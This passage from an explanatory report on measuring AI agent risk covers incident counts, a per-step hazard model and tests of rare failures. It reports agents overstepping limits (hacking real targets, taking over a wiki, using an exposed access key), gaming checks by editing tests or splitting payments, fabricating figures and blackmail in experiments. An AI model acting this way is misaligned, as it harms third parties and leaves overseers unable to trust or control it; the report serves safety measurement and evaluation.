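Here a run is one agent's attempt at one task, and the rate is the chance that a run has an out-of-scope effect. Suppose there are 20 published incidents. If they came from a billion runs, and developers noticed and disclosed every incident, the rate is one in 50 million. If they came from ten million runs, and developers noticed a tenth of the incidents and disclosed a tenth of those, there were 2,000 incidents and the rate is one in 5,000. All these numbers except the 20 are invented, but nothing in the public record rules out either scenario, and their rates differ by a factor of 10,000.

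The first gap in the data needed to compute a rate is the number of runs in which an agent could have harmed a third party, which is not public. Information Age reports that OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". That total is the wrong denominator because OpenAI had not enabled internet access in many of its training environments. Runs in which the agent cannot reach a third party provide little evidence about the risk to third parties, and including billions of them would make almost any rate look negligible.

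The share of incidents that anyone notices is also unknown. The Medicare agent got in and out in June without the Australian government noticing, and OpenAI discovered the breach later when it reviewed old runs. In October the company disclosed four more incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company classed two of them as critical but had taken months to discover or disclose those two.

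Near misses are even less likely to be recorded. If the bakery's manager cancels an unapproved order after ten minutes, no supplier complains and no one files a report, even though the agent acted just as it would have if she had been away. Near misses would outnumber harms, so counting them would give a steadier estimate of how often agents act outside their scope. At present, hardly any incident report includes such a count.

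Selective disclosure is another problem. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it as a message board. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. The company's explanation was that the episode did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

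In September OpenAI introduced a framework for regularly disclosing problems with its agents and published six more cases. In one, an agent looking up earnings figures used somebody's exposed access key without permission, then made up the figures anyway. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), the framework gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. These are sensible criteria for choosing cases that other researchers can learn from, but they mean that a rare and strange failure gets its own report even though a familiar one could become somewhat more common without producing any. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning that the cases do not reflect how often misalignment occurs.

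AISI's test is the exception, because AISI says how many runs there were and reviewed all of them. Ten out of 122 is about 8%. The breakdown by model is more informative:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

This is a real rate, but only for one hacking challenge with open internet access, no misuse filters and a prompt that was sometimes wrong. A bakery would not expect its own agent to attack strangers at the same rate. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent, so the nine runs are weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour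 is in other settings.

It is unclear whether a test like this overstates or understates the rate of harm in deployment. The public versions of these models have filters that AISI had switched off, and most office tasks don't invite an agent to attack anything. Both differences would make the rate lower in deployment. But a deployed agent often has a real mailbox and payment account, and its job involves dealing with third parties all day. The Gemini agents could stop when they discovered that their target was real, but a purchasing agent deals with real suppliers from the start, so no such discovery would prompt it to stop.

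### The incident-to-usage ratio

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) wanted an equivalent of deaths per vehicle mile, but the available data lack the denominator needed for an absolute rate. In an appendix to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by insurers and AI researchers, they instead try to estimate whether the rate is rising or falling by comparing how fast incidents and usage grew between 2023 and 2025.

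They divide each series of data by its own 2023 value, so that it starts at 1, and then average the series into two indices. The incident index combines four:

- incidents with generative or frontier AI in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on media reports and volunteers;
- OpenAI's figures for complaints received and content moderated under the EU's Digital Services Act, and for content it reported to the US centre for missing and exploited children;
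- Anthropic's figures for accounts it banned and content it reported to the same centre;
- lawsuits over generative or frontier AI, of which 173 in the sample date from these three years.

The usage index combines the number of Gemini users, the number of ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that AI models process, and business spending on model access. Business spending has double weight because the other four series mainly reflect consumers.

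By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26:

ratio in 2025 = 3.77 / 19.26 ≈ 0.196

Incidents per unit of usage had thus fallen by about 80%. To check whether this result depended on their choice of data, Trout and colleagues recomputed it without each series in turn and without each possible pair. With one series missing, the 2025 ratio ranged from 0.11 to 0.31. The ratio clearly declined in 44 of the 45 variants. It rose sharply in the remaining one, which left out both the incident database and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' own figures. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to gaps in the 2023 data. For instance, Anthropic reported no content to the centre in 2023, and later figures can't be expressed as a multiple of zero.

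These checks show that no single source drives the decline, but they can't detect an error that most of the sources share. Growing underreporting could be one. Incidents reach the incident database and the courts only if someone notices them and thinks them worth pursuing. If the share of incidents noticed and pursued had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level while AI became routine, the ratio would have dropped by 80% with no improvement in safety. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting is the dominant bias in the incident database.

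Other biases can instead make a company's figures overstate the growth in incidents. A company that invests in detection bans more accounts, and its figures include harm that it prevented. Usage is also hard to measure, because newer models process far more text to answer the same question and Google's usage figures include the AI in ordinary web searches.

The size of the decline also depends heavily on which series one compares, as Trout and colleagues' own pairings show:

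| Incidents | Usage | Period | Growth in incidents | Growth in usage | Ratio at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident index | Usage index | 2023–2025 | 3.8× | 19.3× | 20% |
| AI Incident Database | Business spending on models | 2023–2025 | about 2× | 25× | 9% |
| Lawsuits | Business spending on models | 2023–2025 | about 3× | 25× | 12% |
| OpenAI's moderation figures | Daily messages to ChatGPT | 2024–2025 | 5.1× | 5.8× | 88% |

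Only the last row takes both figures from the same company. In that row, the ratio fell by about 12% in a year, while the two indices together imply a fall of more than half each year. Better detection at OpenAI may be hiding part of the improvement. But the steeper declines may mainly reflect how quickly spending on AI grew.

For deployed agents, the ratio is weak evidence even about the direction of the trend. Most of the data concerns people using chatbots. A copyright lawsuit or a banned account counts as an incident, though neither involves an agent that acted outside its scope, and the bakery's 20,000 unwanted boxes would appear in the index only if the printer sued or a newspaper reported the order. The data also stops at the end of 2025, before most of the incidents in Bouke's audit. Trout and colleagues call their result "directional but not definitive", and note that three annual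 figures are too few to establish a trend statistically and that the ratio doesn't measure the size of losses.

Even a real decline in incidents per unit of usage would do little to reassure third parties. A person can halve their risk of crashing by driving half as much, but a printer can't reduce the number of agents that write to it. The printer's risk depends on the total number of incidents, which nearly quadrupled in two years by Trout and colleagues' own index.

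## How does the probability of an out-of-scope effect build up during a task?

Public incidents don't give a rate per task, but an operator can estimate one for its own agent by looking at what happens inside each run. If a printer's website rejects the purchasing agent's request for a quote, the agent can try again or look for another way in, and each further try is another chance to act outside its scope. A rate per run, like the 8% in AISI's hacking test, therefore holds only for runs of similar length.

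Bouke models this by dividing a run into steps. A step might be one tool call or one exchange of emails, as long as the assessor picks one unit and keeps to it. At each step, one of five things happens:

- The agent completes the task within its scope (probability s).
- The agent stops safely, by reporting that it can't do the task or by handing it to a human (g).
- The agent causes an out-of-scope effect (e).
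- A monitor ends the run (d).
- The run continues.

The attempt budget, K, is the number of steps the agent may take before the software ends the task. If a run uses up its budget, nobody knows how it would have ended with more steps.

A run can end in only one of the four ways. Once the agent has prepared the order, the job is done and it can't go on to place an unapproved one. Anything that ends runs early, including success, therefore lowers the chance of an out-of-scope effect.

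The probability e has two parts. The attempt probability, a, is the chance that a running agent tries something out of scope at a given step. The boundary yield, b, is the chance that such an attempt takes effect because the environment lets it through. So:

e = a × b

If the bank refuses an unapproved payment, the attempt counts towards a, but the run continues. An operator that logs blocked attempts can estimate a and b by counting. In an invented example, the bakery's logs cover 1,605 runs and 10,000 steps. The agent made 200 out-of-scope attempts, and 50 of them took effect, so a = 200/10,000 = 0.02 and b = 50/200 = 0.25. It also completed 1,000 tasks and stopped safely 500 times, so s = 0.10 and g = 0.05. The bakery has no monitor, so d = 0. The other 55 runs used up their budget of 20 steps.

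### From one step to a whole run

Let h be the chance that a run ends at a given step, in whatever way:

h = s + g + e + d

For an out-of-scope effect to happen at step t, the run must first survive t − 1 steps, which has probability (1 − h)^(t − 1), and the effect must then occur, which has probability e. If these probabilities stay the same throughout the run, adding up the steps gives the chance of an out-of-scope effect by step K:

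F(K) = e + e(1 − h) + … + e(1 − h)^(K − 1) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

The fraction e/h is the share of endings that are out-of-scope effects, and the part in square brackets is the chance that the run has ended by step K. For the bakery:

e = 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005

h = 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.005 + 0 = 0.155

F(20) = (0.005/0.155) × (1 − 0.845^20) ≈ 0.031

About 3.1% of runs have an out-of-scope effect. If no printer will make the boxes for €6,000, the agent can't complete the task within its scope. Then s = 0, h falls to 0.055, and F(20) rises to about 6.2%. The probability rises because the agent keeps going for longer, although it is no more likely to overstep at any given step.

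| Steps allowed (K) | Task is possible | Task is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| 50 | 3.2% | 8.6% |
| No limit | 3.2% | 9.1% |

The risk levels off after about 20 steps for the possible task, because nearly all runs have ended by then, but it is still climbing for the impossible one.

The chance of an out-of-scope effect during a task depends on the per-step probabilities of that effect and of success, not only on their ratio. Bouke compares two agents with budgets of ten steps. For each agent, success and an out-of-scope effect are equally likely at every step, and nothing else can end the run early. If both probabilities are 1% per step, the agent has about a 9% chance of an out-of-scope effect. If both are 10%, the chance is about 45%, because more runs reach one of the two outcomes within ten steps.

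An operator can also turn the formula around. If it will accept a chance of at most ε, the largest budget that stays within this tolerance, rounded down to a whole step, is:

K_max = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h)

When ε is at least e/h, no limit is needed because the risk never reaches ε. With a tolerance of 5%, the bakery could let its agent work on a possible task indefinitely, but would have to end an impossible one after 14 steps. With a tolerance of 2%, the limits are five and four steps, respectively. The manager rarely knows beforehand whether a task is possible, so the stricter limit is safer.

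Cutting the step budget from 20 to five lowers the risk on possible tasks from 3.1% to 1.8%, but it also lowers the share of those tasks that the agent completes from 62% to 37%.

### What permissions and the option to stop contribute

The bakery could also reduce the risk by asking the bank to refuse any payment without a second signature, which lowers b, or by giving the agent an easy way to hand a task back to the manager, which should raise g. The table shows the chance of an out-of-scope effect within 20 steps when only one of these values changes.

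| Setting | Task is possible | Task is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Original (b = 0.25, g = 0.05) | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Every out-of-scope attempt takes effect (b = 1) | 11.5% | 21.9% |
| One attempt in 20 takes effect (b = 0.05) | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| The agent never stops safely (g = 0) | 4.2% | 9.5% |
| The agent stops four times as often (g = 0.20) | 1.6% | 2.4% |

The risk is nearly proportional to b, so cutting b to a fifth cuts the risk to about a fifth, whether or not the task is possible. Halving a would reduce the risk as much as halving b, but Bouke notes that a depends largely on training and instructions, which the developer mostly controls, while b depends on permissions and isolation, which whoever runs the environment can change.

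Stopping helps most on impossible tasks, where a fourfold increase in g cuts the risk by more than half. On possible tasks, it makes the agent give up on work it could have finished, and at g = 0.20 the agent would complete only 33% of these tasks. Ideally, an agent would stop often on impossible tasks and seldom on possible ones. An agent that faces an impossible task with no way to stop, no monitor and no limit on its steps will eventually cause an out-of-scope effect, however small e is.

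A monitor counts towards d only if it ends the run. One that writes a report for someone to read the next morning leaves F unchanged. Suppose that the bakery's monitor ends a run at the first blocked attempt. Blocked attempts occur at a rate of 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.015 per step, so d = 0.015, and the risk on a possible task falls only from 3.1% to 2.9%. The reduction is small because the calculation assumes that an agent that has just tried to overstep is no more likely than any other to try again. If some runs are much worse than others, ending them at the first blocked attempt would reduce the risk far more.

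### Evidence that attempts and permissions both matter

Ying and colleagues came close to varying a and b one at a time in their six-domain experiment. The agents worked with or without the authorisation rules in their history, with or without a tool that could break those rules, and with or without pressure to finish. The table combines the runs with and without pressure, so each row covers 300 runs.

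| Rules in the agent's history | Tool that can overstep them | Runs with an out-of-scope effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Absent | 0% |
| Kept | Present | 9.3% |
| Removed | Absent | 0% |
| Removed | Present | 55% |

In the model, b was 0 without the tool and 1 with it, so the increase from 9.3% to 55% must come from a. Pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49% to 61% among runs with the rules removed and the tool present, and the rate fell for one of the five models.

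Summarising the history did no harm when the summary kept the rules. In 100 runs across four other domains, agents with such summaries caused no out-of-scope effects, against a rate of 87% when the summary left the rules out. Keeping a few lines of rules in every summary is one of the easiest safeguards to provide, so an operator has little reason not to check that its own software does it.

These are rates per run, and the published totals are not enough to calculate rates per step. A rate of 55% could come from a chance of about 8% at each of ten steps, or from a single decision when the forbidden tool appeared. The second explanation is probably closer to the truth here, because the software made the tool available only late in the task.

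Measuring a and b separately requires a record of failed attempts. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tried to collect one using a simulated bank. The agents had to transfer money under rules that limited each payment to $1,000 and banned splitting a larger sum into smaller payments. In one version the bank blocked prohibited payments, and in the other it recorded them but let them through. On tasks that required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, attempted a prohibited payment in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%.

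The two figures come from different runs, but Bouke treats them as measurements from the same runs, which would make b one half. Yu and colleagues measured attempted payments in the version where the bank blocked them and completed payments in the version where it didn't. In the second version b should have been close to 1, so the gap between the figures can't measure how much the boundary held back. More likely, the agent behaved differently in the two versions. In the example Yu and colleagues print, the agent tried to send $2,000 at once in the version with blocking, but split it into two payments of $1,000 in the version without.

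Bouke also cites an earlier experiment by Ivanov that records both attempts and effects in the same runs. One model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three, so the boundary failed in about 13% of the runs in which the model tested it. Counting only the three effects would give a failure rate of 12% and leave out that the model made an attempt in nearly every run.

### Impossible tasks and the option to stop

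In the bakery example, the risk doubled when the task became impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) examined what agents do on such tasks. It took programming tasks from existing test collections and altered the automatic tests so that they contradicted the written specification. An agent could then pass only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests or by writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. Such cheating breaches instructions inside a closed environment and harms no third party, but it shows how an agent behaves when it can't reach its goal within the rules.

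The main results come from tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs. The instructions told agents to put the specification first and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, but the software sent each failed submission back for another try, up to ten in all. In the version where two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of tasks. Zhong and colleagues then gave agents a phrase they could use to call for a human and end the run at once. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9% and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's rate improved much less.

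The most obvious explanation is that the phrase raised g, so more runs ended in a safe stop before the agent cheated. Offering a way out may also have made the agents less likely to cheat at each step. The published rates can't separate these two effects because the benchmark did not record a call for a human as a separate outcome, so Bouke is right to be careful about the explanation.

Restricting the agents' access to the tests also reduced cheating. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved their performance. Read-only access helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not stop agents from writing code to recognise a particular test.

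Newer models cheat less on these tasks, but not reliably. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) ran the same version of the benchmark with up to 300 messages per run. Four Claude models, from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8, cheated in 28% to 30% of tasks, and Fable 5 cheated in 18%. Zhong and colleagues had measured 50% for Claude Opus 4.1.

The differences between developers are larger. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small programming tasks on the same principle and ran each model 120 times. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of its 120 runs, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all of them. A newer OpenAI model may do better. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports on the tasks that models appeared to pass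 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs. GPT-5.6 Sol had broken the rules in 71 of its 104 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra in none of its 96.

Instructions can also make a large difference. When Ozer and Nti added one sentence to tell the models that the specification took priority over the tests and that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome, none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 runs. The bakery could tell its agent that "no printer can do this for €6,000" is an acceptable answer. But the bakery can't foresee every conflict, so it also matters what the agent does when nobody has told it which rule takes priority.

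A similar remedy worked in a very different setting. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which ten models had an opportunity to blackmail someone. Giving them a channel for raising concerns cut the rate of harmful actions from 39% to about 1%.

But an agent may have a way to stop and not use it. According to Bouke, a benchmark called FeasiGen tested nine models on 1,036 tasks, each with a necessary tool removed, and the models wrongly carried on in 24% to 74% of cases. In HopRefusalBench, which allows eight web searches per question, the best of ten models stopped correctly only 43% of the time. Further searching also overturned between a fifth and two-thirds of initially correct refusals, so taking more steps can undo a safe stop as well as delay it.

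The best evidence on impossible tasks from outside the laboratory comes from OpenAI's evaluation, where a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the agents' unauthorised message board. That ratio is far larger than in the bakery example, where impossibility doubled the risk and would have less than tripled it even with unlimited steps. The model can produce a ratio this large if agents hardly ever stop. With s = 0.10, e = 0.002, no safe stops and no limit on steps, the chance of an out-of-scope effect is about 2% on a possible task and 100% on an impossible one, a ratio of 51.

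OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* fits this explanation, since it reports that the models rarely "gave up" on a task. It also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. On Bouke's reading of its chart, participation was about zero at the three lowest of seven settings for reasoning effort and rose to about 7% at the highest. But agents stuck on a hard task may also have tried out-of-scope actions more often at each step. The published figures don't show how much of the factor of 47 comes from working longer and how much from trying such actions more often per step.

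### Probabilities that change during the run

The short formula assumes that a, b and the other probabilities stay the same from the first step to the last. ImpossibleBench shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. Averaged over the models tested, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the cheating rate only from 33% to 38%. If every submission had carried the same 33% chance, ten of them would have raised the rate to 98%. Either the agents mostly decided at the outset whether to cheat, or they cheated every time on some tasks and hardly ever on others. An assessor who extrapolated the rate from short runs to long ones would have greatly overestimated the risk.

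The error can also go the other way. When Ozer and Nti told agents that they had already failed several times and been criticised for it, the cheating rate among the three models that cheated in their main experiment rose from 68% to 86%. They had not planned this comparison, so it deserves some caution. But an agent that has really failed ten times may well be more likely to cheat than one on its first try, and short tests would miss this.

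Probabilities can also shift between runs. Liang and colleagues let agents keep notes during ten maintenance jobs in which a test was out of date and the agent was right to update it. With these notes in memory, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 74% of ImpossibleBench tasks, up from 29%, while Fable 5's rate barely changed. In a separate experiment, users told agents not to ask for confirmation during minor coding chores. With notes from those chores in memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in 35% to 81% of simulated high-stakes tasks, compared with almost none without the notes. Similarly, if the bakery's manager tells her agent to stop asking about paper napkins, it may also stop asking before it acts on a €6,000 order.

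The kind of task matters just as much. *CheatBench* (2026) measures cheating across ten categories of work. GPT-6 Astra never cheated at software engineering but always did at menial computation, while Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of games and 100% of knowledge work. The prompt and software around the model also matter. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the prompt and software of its commercial products. So a value of *a* measured on one task with one set-up may not hold for a different task or set-up.

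If the probabilities vary, Bouke replaces the short formula with a longer sum that uses separate values for each step:

F(K) = Σ eₜ × (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ₋₁), t = 1, 2, …, K

This works for any pattern of probabilities, but the assessor needs enough data to estimate each one. The result also depends on the step budget under which the data was collected. An agent that is told it has three steps left may hurry or give up, when it would not with 50 steps left. A bakery that has tested its agent with a budget of 20 steps therefore can't simply put K = 100 into the formula.

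Because a and b are not separate causes, changing one can also change the other. If the bakery's payment system starts to reject orders above €6,000, the agent might place two orders of €3,500, much as Llama split its transfer. The new rule would block one kind of attempt but lead to another that gets through more easily. The table of permissions above changes b but holds a fixed, so it is a first guess at what a stricter limit would achieve. The bakery would have to run the agent under the new limit to learn the actual effect.

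The model also stops at the first out-of-scope effect, so F gives the chance that something goes wrong in a run but not how much goes wrong. An agent that places one unapproved order and then reports its mistake counts the same as one that goes on to place 30 more, although these are very different events for the printer.

### What evaluations fail to record

To estimate every probability in the model, an evaluation has to record each step and how each run ended, and distinguish blocked attempts from those that took effect. Bouke audited 102 evaluations of agents published between January 2025 and September 2026 and found none that recorded everything the model needs.

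| What the evaluation does | Evaluations out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Records out-of-scope effects or breaches of the specification | 87 |
| Records safe stops as an outcome of their own | 26 |
| Does both | 20 |
| Distinguishes blocked attempts from successful ones, at least partly | 23 |
| Fully separates running out of budget from failing | 10 |
| Releases step-by-step records, at least partly | 26 |

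The whole calculation depends on the fifth row. To find the chance of an out-of-scope effect at step 15, an assessor has to know how many runs were still going at that step. The assessor can't work out this number if the evaluation groups runs that were cut off at step 10 with runs that failed for other reasons.

The evaluations also count steps in 17 different units, ranging from tool calls to minutes, so their rates can't be compared directly. Of the 102 evaluations, 90 don't report whether the agent knew its budget, so it's unclear whether their results would hold under a different budget.

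Xu and Wu, whose evaluation came closest, released records of 840 runs with limits of 20 and 32 turns. They logged attempted and completed violations, but not safe stops. They found no unauthorised tool calls at low or maximum reasoning effort, but Bouke points out that their software blocked the prohibited tools. This made b zero, so no violation could have shown up, however often the agents tried.

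Bouke did most of the audit himself, using questions drawn from his own model. A second reader checked 30 of the evaluations and agreed with him on 50% to 90% of answers, depending on the question. The exact counts are therefore uncertain. The main result is more reliable, because even when Bouke resolved every doubtful answer in an evaluation's favour, no evaluation with step-by-step records met all the conditions.

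Later studies may do better. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents working on ImpossibleBench problems had a fixed budget of 20 tool calls and a recognisable safe stop, which was to write "ABORT".

An operator can start collecting data before better benchmarks exist. Bouke proposes a log with one row per step, which the bakery could use to see whether the agent finished, stopped, tried something out of scope or carried on, and whether any out-of-scope attempt took effect. The log should also show when the agent tried to stop and the software ignored it, as happened with the early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Otherwise, an agent that kept trying to stop would appear to have refused to stop.

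## What can tests and logs show about failures that are rare?

The bakery could calculate a rate of out-of-scope effects per step because its agent had caused 50 of them. A better agent might finish thousands of test runs without causing any, and the same calculation would give a rate of zero. The bakery shouldn't believe that figure, since a few thousand runs can easily miss a rare failure.

### What a clean record allows

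Let p be the chance that a run has an out-of-scope effect, and suppose that the runs are independent. The chance that all of n runs are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the highest p at which a clean record would still come up 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if an agent completes n runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 failures a day if the developer's customers start a million runs a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 clean runs are too few to establish that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million clean runs. The FAA's figure of 87,000 rocket flights without a failure comes from the same calculation, with 50%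 confidence instead of 95%.

Repeating the same tasks doesn't lower the bound as much as the formula suggests. If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 tasks run 100 times each, and each task triggers the failure either always or never, the test contains only 30 independent observations and the bound is about 10%. The ImpossibleBench results suggested that real agents can come close to this all-or-nothing pattern.

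Engineers of aircraft software ran into the same limit decades ago. A common requirement for software that could bring down an airliner is less than one failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years on 1,000 computers running in parallel. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that testing can't establish rates this low. Reviewers of aircraft software can at least check the code against a written design. Assessors of AI agents have less to check besides test results, because nobody wrote the underlying model line by line.

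### Extrapolating from the worst test results

Recording a test only as pass or fail leaves out how often the model misbehaves. If an assessor sends a model the same request 10,000 times, the model may misbehave in three of the answers, which makes that request more worrying than one that produces no bad answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information about frequency to forecast failures that a test is too small to reveal.

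They estimate, for each request, the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Then they convert p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. For the ten highest scores in the test, they fit a straight line to the logarithm of this share:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives the score to expect from the worst of n requests:

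ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line on this scale. In the invented example below, the assessor measured the first two rows and extrapolated the rest from the line.

| Number of requests | Chance that the worst request produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
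| 10,000 | 0.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 5% (forecast) |

With one answer per request, the assessor would very probably have seen 1,000 clean results and learned nothing about the last row.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. Such forecasts are useful when the alternative is to report zero failures, but a factor of ten is also the difference between neighbouring levels in the drone table. The method underestimated the risk in about a third of cases. Jones and colleagues did not check it at the scale of billions of requests, where developers would most want to use it, because measuring the true answer there is impractical.

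A forecast of rare failures can be wrong even if the test requests and deployment requests come from the same source, as the forecast assumes. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real messages to chatbots that had been labeled as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

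One cause is that a small test may leave out a whole kind of request. Suppose that one supplier email in 50,000 announces a bankruptcy, and that the purchasing agent reacts by emptying the payment account to secure the boxes. A test on a thousand ordinary emails wouldn't reveal this, and a line fitted to their scores would describe only how the agent handles ordinary emails. A better forecasting method wouldn't help if the common inputs carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that its worst failures fall closer to the line, which a developer can do but a bakery that rents its model can't. On the toxic messages, this training cut the squared error of the forecasts for one small model by a median factor of 3.3.

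### Searching for failures on purpose

Developers also use red teams, people or programs that try to make a system fail. A red team might find 40 emails that trick the purchasing agent into overpaying. The bakery would have 40 problems to fix, but it still wouldn't know how often such emails arrive. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make this objection to automated red teaming in general in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They argue that it finds failures by moving away from ordinary inputs, so it doesn't show how probable those failures are. Jones and colleagues add that such a search can find failures too rare to happen in practice and miss others by searching the wrong inputs.

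A tester can keep the probability by recording how far the search has moved. Eshra and colleagues do this in stages. As an invented example, take 100 prompts and keep the 10 with the worst answers. Generate 100 prompts similar to those 10, and again keep the worst 10. If 20 of the next 100 cross the line that counts as a failure, then:

p ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002

Testing 300 prompts at random would have found 0.6 failures on average. Eshra and colleagues estimated failure probabilities this low with as few as 200 evaluations, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they built their prompts with a mathematical procedure, and they warn against reading the results as failure rates in deployment. They also studied answers that were too long or repetitive, which waste money but don't harm third parties.

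*Importance sampling* changes the model instead of the prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to make an unsafe copy of a model, sample answers from the copy, and correct for the difference between the two models. If the copy gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to write each of those answers, the original's rate is 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. The paper reports estimates of about this size from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of including any harmful answers. Each estimate is for one prompt, so an assessor still has to find out which prompts occur.

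Schwarzer and Niekum object that producing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. Testing agents has already proved dangerous, since the Hugging Face breach began in an evaluation. A tester looking for the worst an agent can do therefore has to keep it in a closed environment, where the agent may notice that its suppliers aren't real.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested a new model on real prompts instead of artificial ones. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had the new model write another. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers, and the researchers used these counts to forecast how often each kind would occur after release. After the release, they ran the same grader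 on real traffic to check the forecasts.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) forecasts how often models would show particular behaviors in three releases. For the latest, GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts before looking at the real rates. The paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model does sums in a web browser and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which they expect to be able to fix.

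Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because when some misbehaviours are far more common than others, even a crude forecast will correlate well with the real rates. A harder test is to compare the simulation with a baseline forecast that the new model will behave exactly like the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the baseline on 11 of the 20 misbehaviours and was no better overall. However, it beat the baseline on 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers need a warning in those cases, so the method seems useful.

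Replaying logs doesn't catch the rarest failures. OpenAI puts the limit of detection at about one in 200,000 messages, and Williams and colleagues note that a million replayed conversations would probably not include a catastrophe that happens once in ten million. The bakery can detect even less, because its logs hold only 1,605 runs. If it replayed them all and found no failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.2% on the failure rate.

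Agents are also harder to replay than chatbots, because what an agent does next depends on what its tools return. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses for 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. When the simulator had access to the original run, the code and past responses, a model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. A person, such as a printer angry about an unpaid invoice, may be harder to simulate than a file system.

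### Why a rate from a test may not carry over

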